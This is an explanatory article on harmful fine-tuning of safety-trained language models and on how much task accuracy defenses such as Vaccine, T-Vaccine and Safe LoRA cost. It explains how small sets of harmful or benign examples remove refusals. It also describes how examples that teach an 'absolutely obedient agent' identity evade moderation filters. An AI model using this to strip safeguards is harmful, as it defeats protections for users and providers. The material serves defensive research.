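# What defenses against harmful fine-tuning cost in task accuracy

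## Harmful fine-tuning and the three points at which it is defended against

Harmful fine-tuning is the further training of a safety-trained language model on data that contain harmful examples, after which the model answers requests it used to refuse. It can be a deliberate attack or an accident caused by a badly cleaned dataset. Researchers have proposed dozens of defenses since 2023. Most of them alter what the model learns or its final weights, so they may make the model worse at the task it was fine-tuned for.

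### Safety training, supervised fine-tuning and LoRA

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across a large body of text. At that point, the model has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers add this tendency afterwards through safety training, which researchers usually call alignment. They may train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or collect human preferences between answers and train the model towards the preferred ones (reinforcement learning from human feedback).

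Training on requests paired with refusals is a case of supervised fine-tuning. The developer gathers prompts $x_i$ together with the answers $y_i$ that the model ought to give, and then looks for a change $\Delta\theta$ to the model's weights $\theta$ that makes those answers more probable:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \; -\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i;\, \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

This formula has no term for safety. A company that wants a model to sort its support tickets uses the same procedure with a different dataset. Because the formula measures only how well the model fits the new answers, training can weaken the model's refusals, either because they conflict with those answers or because the update happens to change weights they depend on.

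Retraining all the weights of a large model is expensive, so many people use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and trains only a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + AB$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $A$ is $d \times r$ and $B$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is very small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The trained correction is called an adapter. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes LoRA as cheaper and needing less data, and full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, as having higher potential quality. Most experiments on defenses use LoRA.

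### How refusals disappear

Most of this research is about commercial services in which a user uploads a file of examples, the provider trains its own safety-trained model on them, and the user gets access to the result through the provider's servers. Google runs such a service for its Gemini models, as Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* explains. OpenAI, whose service featured in the early attacks, is phasing out its own. According to OpenAI's deprecation schedule, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to newcomers on May 7, 2026, and will stop accepting new jobs from existing customers on January 6, 2027.

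Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) describe who controls what in a fine-tuning service in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, a survey they have kept up to date. The user chooses only the data. The provider chooses the training algorithm and its settings, and may inspect or filter the uploaded data. Some users include harmful examples on purpose, but Huang and colleagues think it is more common that users did not or could not clean their data. In either case, the provider serves the harmful answers from its own machines and may be held responsible for them.

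Fine-tuning on very few harmful examples can make a model comply with other harmful requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests with compliant answers for less than 20 cents. They then gave the model 330 other harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst grade rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, it rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to 80.3% with fifty. The ten examples made up the whole training set, whereas a user with a real task would dilute them with data for that task. Most later experiments therefore vary the harmful ratio, the share of the fine-tuning data that is harmful.

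The milder case is benign fine-tuning, in which a developer has harmless data and no bad intentions. Qi and colleagues found that this also weakens refusals. One pass over Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, raised the share of answers graded most harmful from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

Fine-tuning can still weaken refusals in newer models. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned eight chat models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on five harmless datasets, for a total of 138 runs. In 84 of the runs, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. General instruction data weakened refusals in most runs, whereas mathematics and medical exam questions mostly did not. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct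 gave a plan for robbing a bank after training on 1,600 Alpaca examples, but still declined after the same amount of training on school mathematics. OLMo-2-13B was the exception, with compliance rising by 23 to 35 points after training on mathematics. Full fine-tuning did more damage than LoRA on the same models. Three runs with the same model and data but different random seeds could differ by as much as 26 points, so a single run may misrepresent how well a defense works.

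The evidence on mathematics data conflicts. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety loss in two models after plain LoRA training on GSM8K, a mathematics dataset. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, kept its refusals in the experiments of Cao and colleagues. Training settings may explain the difference, since Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made benign fine-tuning more damaging. A developer with a narrow, harmless dataset is probably safer than one with broad instruction data, but should still test the model's refusals.

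Cao and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the internal states of each original model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. When applied to the internal state at the last word of the request, the classifier worked as well as before in all 138 fine-tuned models, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. The models refused less even though the distinction between harmful and harmless requests had survived, at least in a form that a classifier could read. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to repair a model after benign fine-tuning, but the experiment did not cover training on harmful data.

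### Three points of defense

Providers do not usually consider repeating the safety training after every fine-tuning job, and Huang and colleagues give two reasons. Training on a large alignment dataset for each customer takes a lot of compute, and it could make the model worse at the customer's task. Defenses try to provide the same protection with less compute and less harm to the task, and the literature groups them by when they act.

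An **alignment-stage defense** changes the safety training, before any user data arrive, so that later training is less likely to undo it. According to *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing defenses, these defenses typically add small perturbations, harmful examples or simulated fine-tuning steps to the original safety training. Vaccine, one of the earliest, perturbs the model's internal representations while it learns to refuse. The provider applies the defense once for all customers, but must do so without knowing what data they will use. *Antibody* (2026) objects that such a model may not withstand long fine-tuning or high learning rates.

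A **fine-tuning-stage defense** changes the data, the prompt or the training rule while the model learns the user's task. One approach mixes refusals into the user's data, and another penalizes movement away from the safety-trained model. *Surgery* (2026), a defense of this type, describes their purpose as preserving the model's original alignment by limiting that movement and filtering out harmful data.

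Filtering the uploaded data does not reliably prevent harmful fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues tested a moderation model that let through 7.71% of harmful examples and removed 3.64% of harmless ones. At those rates, an upload of 1,000 examples, 100 of them harmful, would keep about eight harmful examples and lose about 33 harmless ones. Filters also miss data that do not look harmful. Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples that trained the model to regard itself as an absolutely obedient agent, and no moderation tool they tried flagged any of them. After GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on these examples for ten passes, 87.3% of its answers to harmful instructions received the worst grade for harmfulness.

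A **post-hoc defense** changes the weights after fine-tuning to restore refusals while keeping the new skill. Safe LoRA, for instance, projects the finished adapter onto directions associated with safety. *Antibody* says these defenses give the provider more control, because a repair can be applied to whatever model comes out, while defenses at the other two stages may work only under particular fine-tuning settings. The repair has to separate the harmful part of the update from the useful part, which is difficult because both are in the same weight changes.

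The survey by Huang and colleagues now has a fourth category, removing harmful text from the pretraining data. Whoever trains the model from scratch makes this decision, long before anyone chooses among the other three.

Who can use a defense depends on who holds the weights. A provider that trains on uploaded data controls all three stages. A company that publishes its weights, as Meta does with Llama, controls only the first, because it can't control how people train the model after downloading it or whether they repair it. A well-meaning developer who downloads the weights can apply defenses at the second and third stages, but an attacker will not apply them.

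Some current services fall in between. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a service where customers fine-tune open-weight models on the company's hardware but write the training loop themselves, including the loss function. Because customers decide whether to use a defense that alters the training rule, the company cannot enforce one during fine-tuning the way a provider can when customers only upload a data file.

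### The recurring tasks and the safety scores

To see what a defense costs, researchers need a task with a score. The same handful come up again and again.

| Task | What the model has to do | Usual score |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Decide whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | Accuracy |
| AGNews | Assign a news item to one of four topics | Accuracy |
| GSM8K | Solve a school mathematics word problem | Accuracy of the final number |
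| AlpacaEval | Follow an open-ended instruction | Quality as rated by GPT-4 |
| Dialogue summarization | Summarize a conversation | Rouge-1 F1, the overlap in words with a reference summary |

The tasks differ widely in difficulty. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B, with no further defense, on each of the first four with some harmful data mixed in. It scored 94.8% on SST-2 and 89.2% on AGNews, but only 23.4% on GSM8K. A two-point loss is therefore proportionally much larger on GSM8K's mathematics problems than on SST-2's film reviews. The last two tasks have no single right answer, so their scores measure "accuracy" only in a loose sense.

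Papers commonly measure safety in two ways. The *harmful score* is the percentage of answers to harmful prompts that a classifier marks as unsafe. Huang and colleagues compute it with a moderation model on 500 prompts kept out of training. The *attack success rate* is the percentage of harmful prompts with which the model complies, as judged by another language model or by a crude rule that searches the answer for stock phrases of refusal and can mistake gibberish for compliance. Lower is better on both measures. Scores are safe to compare only within one setup, because a different classifier, judge or set of prompts changes what is measured. Papers also use names such as "harmfulness score" for several of these measures.

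### Harmful data barely touch task accuracy

One might expect a model that has learned from poisoned data to do its job worse. Huang and colleagues checked this in *Vaccine*. They took the version of Llama-2-7B without safety training, taught it to refuse with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and then trained it on 1,000 examples for SST-2, of which they made between none and a fifth harmful. These are the results with no defense beyond that ordinary safety training:

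| Harmful ratio | 0% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score | 48.6 | 49.8 | 52.6 | 55.2 | 60.0 |
| Fine-tune accuracy (%) | 94.2 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 94.4 | 94.2 |

The harmful score rises by 11.4 points, while accuracy ends where it began. The best and worst columns differ by only three of the 500 test sentences. Presumably, the 800 film-review examples that remain at the highest ratio are still enough for learning a two-way choice, and learning to answer requests for harmful advice does not affect the sentiment labels because those requests look nothing like film reviews.

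The result comes from SST-2, an easy task on which the model is close to its ceiling. Accuracy on a harder task might fall more when harmful examples replace useful ones. The model was also not very safe to start with, since it gave unsafe answers to almost half the harmful prompts even when trained on entirely clean data. The survey by Huang and colleagues repeats the finding using the same measurements, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

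A user who checks the fine-tuned model only on the task, as most users would, sees no sign that it has lost its safety. Because harmful data barely lower task accuracy on these figures, the undefended model is also a demanding standard of comparison. It already has the full benefit of the user's data, and a defense that blocks the harmful data's influence can recover almost no accuracy to offset any of that benefit it removes.

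## How to measure what a defense costs

A provider wants a defense to have two properties, which Huang and colleagues call resistance and stability in their survey. Resistance means that the model stays harmless after training on the user's data, and it is measured by the harmful score. A defense has stability if the model does the user's task about as well as it would have without the defense. Measuring this requires comparing two trained models, one with the defense and one without, and choices about how to train and test them can change the result by several points.

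### Accuracy cost and share of gain lost

The simplest measure is the accuracy cost, in percentage points. If $A_u$ is the fine-tune accuracy of the undefended baseline and $A_d$ that of the defended model, then

$$\text{accuracy cost} = A_u - A_d$$

A negative cost means that the defended model did better. This measure ignores how much fine-tuning achieved in the first place, so a second one divides the cost by the gain over the starting model's accuracy, $A_0$:

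$$\text{share of gain lost} = \frac{A_u - A_d}{A_u - A_0}$$

In a constructed example, fine-tuning raises a model's accuracy on one task from 40% to 60%, and the defended model reaches 57%. The defense lowers accuracy by 3 points, or 15% of the gain. On another task, fine-tuning raises accuracy from 90% to 94%, and the defended model reaches 91%. The loss is again 3 points, but this is 75% of the gain, so the user gets only a 1-point improvement from training.

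At a share of 100%, the model is no more accurate on the task than it was before fine-tuning. The share is unreliable when the gain is small and meaningless when there is none. In *Beyond Average Safety* (2026), which compares eight defenses in one setup, Qwen-3.5-4B scored 89.0% on AGNews both before and after undefended fine-tuning.

The starting model for every defense should be the model after ordinary safety training. In the same experiments, that training lowered Qwen-3.5-4B's accuracy on GSM8K from 28.0% to 17.0%, so measuring the gain from the model before safety training would give a different share.

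### The procedure

Published costs are hard to compare because papers use different models, datasets and evaluation methods, as *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. For example, the original experiments on Safe LoRA and SaLoRA, two defenses for LoRA training, differ in the layers they train, the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, the harmful questions and the judge. A developer who wants a reliable figure should run the whole comparison in one setup:

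1. Fix the task, the test items and the scoring rule.
2. Tune the undefended baseline for task accuracy, using validation items that are not in the test set.
3. Train the defended model on the same user data, with the same number of passes and the same amount of tuning.
4. Repeat step 3 at several defense strengths, from very weak to very strong.
5. Choose every checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) by one rule, and state the rule.
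6. Train each model with several random seeds.
7. Do all of this on clean data and at several harmful ratios.

A badly trained baseline makes a defense seem to reduce accuracy less than it does. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Qwen-3.5-9B scored 38.0% on GSM8K as released, 25.0% after safety training and only 30.0% after undefended fine-tuning. With Booster, an alignment-stage defense, it reached 59.7% after fine-tuning, 29.7 points higher than without a defense. The undefended model could probably have learned much more from the same data with other settings, since every model in the experiment used the same learning rate for fine-tuning. *DataRx* (2026) tried two learning rates and found that the higher one generally gave better task accuracy.

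Training settings also affect safety. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a collection of harmless instructions, and measured an attack success rate of 16.0%. Better choices of learning rate, batch size and similar settings reduced it to 4.6% without any defense, while answer quality rose from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10. On Alpaca, tuning these settings reduced the attack success rate from 18.5% to 8.1%, but quality fell from 4.98 to 4.67. Tuning them may help less when a user's data contain harmful examples. It still makes sense to include undefended models trained at a few different learning rates in any comparison, because a defense adds nothing if one of them is as safe and accurate as the defended model.

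Defenses also need tuning. *AsFT* (2025) reports that two rival defenses that rely on added safety data work well only within a narrow range of learning rates, and that harmful scores rise quickly outside it. A test at a single learning rate may therefore favor whichever defense suits that rate. *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) reports its search over settings for all the defenses it compares, which is good practice.

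The rule for choosing a checkpoint matters because accuracy and safety change at different times during training. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained four models for five passes on tasks with checkable answers. Accuracy was generally highest at the end, while harmful answers generally became more common in the first two passes and rarer later. Comparing an early checkpoint of one model with a late checkpoint of another would therefore confuse the effect of the defense with that of training time. The researchers recommend choosing settings by task performance, as a practitioner would, and show that the accuracy lost with Safe LoRA depends on whether its checkpoint is chosen for accuracy or safety.

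*TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on safety training, makes a similar choice when it selects the most harmful version of each attack that stays within a limit on how much general ability the model loses. It then reports the results again with a different limit and with no limit, so readers can see how much the conclusions depend on the rule.

Tests on clean data measure how much task accuracy an ordinary customer loses to a defense, while contaminated data are needed to measure the protection the provider gets in return. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) found that freezing some of a model's parameters can help when few of the examples are harmful. It recommends reporting both the range of harmful ratios where a defense helps and the ratio at which it fails. The harmful examples in the user's data should also differ from those used to build the defense and those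 used to test it. Otherwise, as Huang and colleagues note, the defender already knows the attack.

### How large a cost has to be before a test can detect it

A test set is only a sample of the items a model could face, so any accuracy measured on it has a margin of error. For items marked right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ items:

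$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 500 test items and 94% accuracy, the standard error of a model's measured accuracy is about 1.1 points. The accuracy loss is the difference between the undefended and defended models' measured accuracies, and its standard error is $\sqrt{\text{SE}_u^2 + \text{SE}_d^2}$, or about 1.5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so a measured loss of 1 point is compatible with anything from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 2.

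Many published accuracy losses are this small. When Huang and colleagues tested *Vaccine* on 500 film-review sentences at five harmful ratios, the results ranged from a 1.8-point loss to a 0.8-point gain. By this calculation, none of the five can be distinguished from zero. Even the 3-point losses in the constructed example would be hard to distinguish from zero on 500 items. With 105 items and 60% accuracy, the standard error is about 4.8 points per model, so the test could detect only a very large loss.

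Researchers can reduce the error by comparing the two models item by item. Both models tend to find the same items hard, and pairing removes that shared variation. If $r$ is the correlation between their scores, Miller's formula becomes

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_u^2 + \text{SE}_d^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_u\,\text{SE}_d}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error in the first example falls from 1.5 points to 1.1. If the models answer with some randomness, averaging several answers to each question lowers it further. In a 164-question example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), pairing and averaging together reduce the standard error from about 4 points to between 1 and 2. Readers cannot do this from published averages, because they need each model's result on each question.

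A small enough test will miss almost any loss in accuracy, so failing to detect a loss doesn't show that a defense has little effect on accuracy. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a better method, equivalence testing with bounds fixed in advance. The researcher decides how large a loss would be negligible, say 1 percentage point, and then checks that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that bound. For two models at 94% accuracy, without pairing their results by test item, this would take more than 4,300 items even if the measured loss were zero.

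All these formulas cover only the choice of test items. Training the same model again with a different random seed also changes its accuracy. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than the effect of any change they had made to the data or the training method. To have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, when results vary between seeds with standard deviation $\sigma$, they calculate that each of the two models needs about this many runs:

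$$n_{\text{seeds}} \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Their standard deviation was 4.4 points, so detecting a 3-point drop in accuracy would take 46 runs of each model. If the standard deviation were 1 point, it would take about three runs of each.

Results tend to be noisiest on the tasks where a loss of accuracy is easiest to see. For undefended Qwen-3.5-4B in *Beyond Average Safety*, the standard deviation over three seeds was 1.6 points on SST-2 and 6.4 on GSM8K. SST-2 is less noisy, but fine-tuning added only 3.3 points there, so a defense has little gain to remove.

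It also helps to look at the individual runs to see whether a few bad ones caused a gap. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning over 15 seeds. At least 76% of each gap remained after dropping the best and worst fifth of the seeds, so most of each gap did not come from a few bad runs. Two or three runs are too few for this check.

Safety scores also vary between seeds, as the runs by Cao and colleagues showed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained five copies of a small Llama model identically except for the seed. In the most extreme case, the copies' rates of compliance with harmful requests ranged from 73% to 82%.

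### Comparing defenses at equal safety

Most defenses have a setting that controls their strength. The weakest setting barely affects task accuracy but offers almost no protection, while the strongest may stop the model from learning the task at all. A small loss in accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without the harmful score measured at the same setting.

For example, the table gives results from *Beyond Average Safety* for Qwen-3.5-4B on GSM8K, with 500 harmful examples added, half the 1,000-example training budget. SafeGrad adjusts training steps that conflict with safety, and AsFT penalizes movement away from a direction associated with safety. Chance-constrained training, the paper's own method, corrects a step only when it would exceed a limit on lost safety.

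| Model | Harmful score | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy cost (points) | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 35.0 | 17.0 | – | – |
| Undefended baseline | 63.7 | 63.3 | 0 | 0% |
| SafeGrad | 49.5 | 54.2 | 9.1 | 20% |
| Chance-constrained training | 36.0 | 26.7 | 36.6 | 79% |
| AsFT | 34.8 | 13.8 | 49.5 | 107% |

SafeGrad loses by far the least accuracy, but its model gives unsafe answers to almost half the harmful prompts. The other two defenses keep the harmful score close to the starting model's, so their accuracy can be compared fairly, and chance-constrained training scores 12.9 points higher. The paper proposes, as a general rule, comparing accuracy only among defenses that keep harm at the starting model's level. On SST-2, the same three defenses reduce accuracy by between 0.6 and 2.1 points, and someone who saw only those results might think all three had almost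 no effect on accuracy.

The comparison used only 200 test items, and the accuracy of chance-constrained training had a standard deviation of 11 points over three seeds. The rival defenses ran at fixed settings, taken from their original papers where possible, so AsFT might have kept more accuracy with a weaker penalty, but with a somewhat higher harmful score.

Testing a defense at several strengths shows how safety and answer quality change together. Kim and colleagues did this for a defense that blends the model's weights at each training step with a running average that begins at the original model. With a blending coefficient of 0.25, the attack success rate on Dolly fell from 16.0% to 2.7% and answer quality fell from 4.46 to 4.33. With a coefficient of 0.4, the attack success rate reached zero, but quality fell to 3.29. Reporting only one of these settings would give the wrong impression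 of the defense. Some of the differences may be noise, since quality was 4.00 at a coefficient of 0.01, lower than at 0.25.

To compare two defenses, one can plot accuracy against harmful score at every strength of each defense, choose the highest acceptable harmful score, and find the best accuracy each defense achieves at or below it. The result may not hold for another model. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025), a theoretical analysis, finds that when a defense limits how far the weights can move, the trade-off between safety and capability depends on how sensitive the model is to small changes to its safety-trained weights.

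Whether two defenses are equally safe also depends on the prompts used to test them. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, after training on GSM8K, was safer than the original model on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another. Two defenses that score the same on one safety benchmark may score differently on another, so it helps to use at least two.

### What fine-tune accuracy misses

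A defended model can match the baseline on the user's task and still be worse in other ways, including in general ability. A broad benchmark such as MMLU-Pro can detect losses in subjects like law or chemistry that a sentiment test would miss, and *TamperBench* tracks MMLU-Pro scores alongside safety. Researchers should run the benchmark both before and after fine-tuning, because some alignment-stage defenses lower the score before the model is trained on any user data.

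The harmful score does not measure over-refusal either, since a model that refuses everything would do perfectly on it. The XSTest benchmark measures over-refusal by counting how many of 250 harmless but dangerous-sounding requests a model refuses. This check is especially important for defenses that add refusals to the training data. Kim and colleagues also scored their models on harmless but complex prompts. The tuned settings that made Llama-2-7B-Chat safer on Dolly lowered this score from 80.5 to 74.8, a loss that the main quality rating did not show.

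Fine-tuning on a task with very short answers can leave a model unable to write coherent prose. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions and found that some then answered harmful requests with a single letter or word. Llama Guard, the safety classifier they used, marked many of these useless answers as unsafe. A defense that only restored coherent writing would therefore appear to have made the model safer. The researchers recommend measuring perplexity, or how improbable the text is according to another language model. High perplexity suggests this problem, and reading a few dozen answers will usually confirm it.

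Finally, a defense may need extra computation or data. *Vaccine* runs the model forwards and backwards twice in each step of safety training, which raised the time per step on Llama-2-7B from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds. The provider does this training only once, whereas a defense applied during fine-tuning adds overhead to every job. Some defenses also need safety examples, and *Safety at One Shot* (2026) criticizes Lisa, which brings safety data into fine-tuning, for the amount it requires. Seconds per step, memory use and the number of added examples are easy to record, and a provider can multiply them by the number of jobs it expects to run.

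## Task accuracy after hardened safety training

An alignment-stage defense doesn't change the customer's training run, so any loss of accuracy comes from a worse starting point. Weights that make refusals harder to train away may also make it harder to learn tasks involving film reviews or arithmetic. The undefended baseline here is a model with ordinary safety training that was trained on the same customer data.

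### How Vaccine hardens refusals

Huang and colleagues designed Vaccine around what they call harmful embedding drift, a change in a model's hidden embeddings, which are the numbers that each attention layer outputs for a given input. They fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on SST-2 data mixed with harmful examples, and compared its embeddings for the original safety-training prompts before and after fine-tuning. The embeddings moved further when the data contained more harmful examples.

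Some drift is unavoidable when weights change. If a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$, and fine-tuning adds $\Delta W$ to that matrix, the output moves by $\Delta W x$, even for prompts that never appeared in the customer's data. Huang and colleagues suspect that if the embedding moves far enough, it no longer carries the right information about the prompt and the model fails to refuse. Their evidence is a correlation, in which the drift, the loss on refusals and the harmful score all rose with the harmful ratio.

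Vaccine trains the model to refuse even when its embeddings have moved in the worst possible direction. Let $\epsilon$ be a perturbation added to the embeddings of all the layers, and let $\mathcal{L}$ be the loss on the refusal $y_i$ to a harmful prompt $x_i$. The provider then solves

$$\min_{w}\;\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(x_i, y_i;\, w, \epsilon)$$

The inner maximization searches for the perturbation that makes the refusals least likely, with its length limited to the defense strength $\rho$. The outer minimization adjusts the weights $w$ to keep the refusals likely despite that perturbation.

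Solving the inner problem exactly for every batch would be slow, so Huang and colleagues treat the loss as a linear function of the perturbation. A linear function rises fastest along its gradient, so the worst perturbation of length $\rho$ points that way. For layer $l$, with embedding $e_l$, it is

$$\epsilon_l = \rho\,\frac{\nabla_{e_l}\mathcal{L}}{\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|}$$

where the denominator is the length of all the layers' gradients joined into one long vector. The layers share a single budget of $\rho$, and those where the loss is most sensitive receive most of it. In a made-up model with two layers whose gradients have lengths 3 and 4, the joint length is 5, so $\rho = 2$ gives perturbations of length 1.2 and 1.6.

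Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Run the model forwards and backwards on a batch of harmful prompts with refusals, and record the gradient at each layer's embedding.
2. Scale those gradients to get the perturbations.
3. Run the model on the same batch again with the perturbations added, and update the weights with the resulting gradient.

To avoid doubling the time per step, Huang and colleagues also tried computing a new perturbation only once every 100 steps, which added just 2% to the time of ordinary safety training. This version had a harmful score of 51.0, against 50.4 for regular Vaccine and 59.2 without a defense. Its accuracy on SST-2 was 95.2%, against 92.4% for regular Vaccine and 94.4% without a defense. The result comes from a single comparison on an easy task, but if it holds up, a provider could get most of Vaccine's protection with no loss of accuracy on SST-2.

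### Vaccine's accuracy cost on four tasks

In their main experiments, Huang and colleagues safety-trained Llama-2-7B on 2,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals, merged the resulting adapter into the weights, and trained a new adapter on 1,000 examples of user data. The table gives Vaccine's results on SST-2 and their difference from the undefended baseline.

| Harmful ratio | 0% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | Mean |
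|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score with Vaccine | 42.4 | 42.2 | 42.8 | 48.2 | 56.6 | 46.4 |
| Reduction in harmful score | 6.2 | 7.6 | 9.8 | 7.0 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| Accuracy with Vaccine (%) | 92.6 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 93.8 | 95.0 | 93.4 |
| Accuracy cost (points) | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.6 | −0.8 | 1.0 |

On average, the harmful score fell from 53.2 to 46.4 and accuracy from 94.4% to 93.4%. The paper's averages are worth recomputing, because two of them, both for rival defenses, do not match the values in their table rows. The harmful score for VLGuard, which mixes safety examples into the user's data, averages 52.3 rather than the printed 60.2. Accuracy for the defense that penalizes changes to the model's outputs averages 85.3% rather than the printed 59.1%.

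With Vaccine, accuracy was 1.0 point lower on OPT-2.7B, 0.8 lower on Vicuna-7B, and 0.6 to 2.2 lower on Llama-2-7B across five sizes of user dataset. No single comparison on 500 sentences can detect a 1-point loss, but all of these comparisons showed a loss, so a real loss of about a point seems more likely than none.

The accuracy loss was largest, at 2.2 points, with 500 user examples and smallest, at 0.6, with 2,500. The reduction in harmful score also shrank, from 8.2 points to 6.0. Longer training may undo more of the hardening, including whatever made the task harder to learn. Huang and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the rise in accuracy at high harmful ratios.

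The other three tasks give a mixed picture:

- **AGNews:** accuracy was 89.2% with and without Vaccine, while the harmful score fell from 52.6 to 41.6.
- **GSM8K:** accuracy fell from 23.4% to 22.4%, and the harmful score only from 68.4 to 65.0.
- **AlpacaEval:** the win rate against an older OpenAI model rose from 43.1% to 44.2%, while the harmful score fell from 67.8 to 54.0. With 200 test prompts, the standard error of that difference is about 5 points, so the gain is no evidence of an improvement.

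Before fine-tuning on user data, the Vaccine-trained model scored 17.6% on SST-2 and 2.2% on GSM8K. The SST-2 score is far below the 50% expected from guessing, presumably because the model did not yet answer with only a label. If the ordinary safety-trained model started from about the same level, Vaccine eliminated about 1% of the accuracy gain from fine-tuning on SST-2 and about 5% of the gain on GSM8K.

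The GSM8K figure is uncertain. In a second comparison, apparently with more harmful data, accuracy fell from 23.2% to 20.2%, or about 14% of the gain. When the researchers used one adapter for both safety training and the user's task, Vaccine raised accuracy from 18.6% to 21.6%. The standard error of these differences is about 2.6 points, so a 3-point change in either direction could be due to chance.

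### What a stronger perturbation does

Huang and colleagues also varied $\rho$ on SST-2. Without Vaccine, the harmful score at a 10% harmful ratio was 55.2 and accuracy was 94.4%.

| Perturbation strength $\rho$ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score | 54.4 | 56.8 | 54.4 | 49.0 | 46.2 | 44.2 |
| Fine-tune accuracy (%) | 94.4 | 95.0 | 94.4 | 93.6 | 92.8 | 89.0 |

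Vaccine did almost nothing up to $\rho = 1$. Raising $\rho$ from 1 to 5 lowered the harmful score by 8.2 points and accuracy by 1.6. Raising it from 5 to 10 lowered the harmful score by only another 2.0 points, but accuracy by another 3.8. A provider who kept raising $\rho$ would therefore lose increasing amounts of accuracy for each further point of reduction in the harmful score. The total accuracy loss of 5.4 points is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be sampling noise.

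Even at the strongest setting, $\rho = 10$, the model gave unsafe answers to 221 of the 500 harmful prompts. Most of that harm was probably present before fine-tuning, since the Vaccine-trained model from the main experiments already had a harmful score of 43.8 at that point. This left little further damage to prevent at $\rho = 10$. Vaccine can slow the loss of refusals but can't add any that the original safety training failed to teach.

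The direction of the perturbation matters as well as its size. When Huang and colleagues added random noise instead of following the gradient, a moderate amount cut accuracy to 73.8% and left the harmful score at 56.0. More noise lowered the harmful score to 16.6 but cut accuracy to 46.6%, slightly worse than guessing.

### T-Vaccine: perturbing selected layers

In *Targeted Vaccine*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested whether every layer needs a perturbation by perturbing only the first few layers of Llama-2-7B, then gradually adding more. The harmful score was lowest, at 14.6, with about 20 layers perturbed, and rose to 23.8 with all 32. The last ten layers also had small gradients on harmful data, which suggested that these layers matter less for safety.

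Their method, T-Vaccine, uses those gradients to choose layers. If $s_l$ is the length of the gradient at layer $l$ on a batch of harmful questions and answers, the probability of selecting that layer is

$$p_l = \frac{s_l}{\sum_{j} s_j}$$

At each step, T-Vaccine samples eight layers using these probabilities, perturbs and trains them, and freezes the rest. It recalculates the probabilities every 200 steps. Freezing most of the layers cuts memory use from 34 gigabytes to 23, so the safety training fits on a consumer graphics card.

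On SST-2, averaged over harmful ratios from 0% to 40%, T-Vaccine reduced the harmful score from 39.5 to 19.8 and lowered accuracy from 94.4% to 92.0%. Vaccine did worse than T-Vaccine on both measures, with a harmful score of 27.9 and accuracy of 91.6%. TAR, which simulates attacks during safety training, had higher accuracy than T-Vaccine, at 93.7%, but also a higher harmful score, at 24.1.

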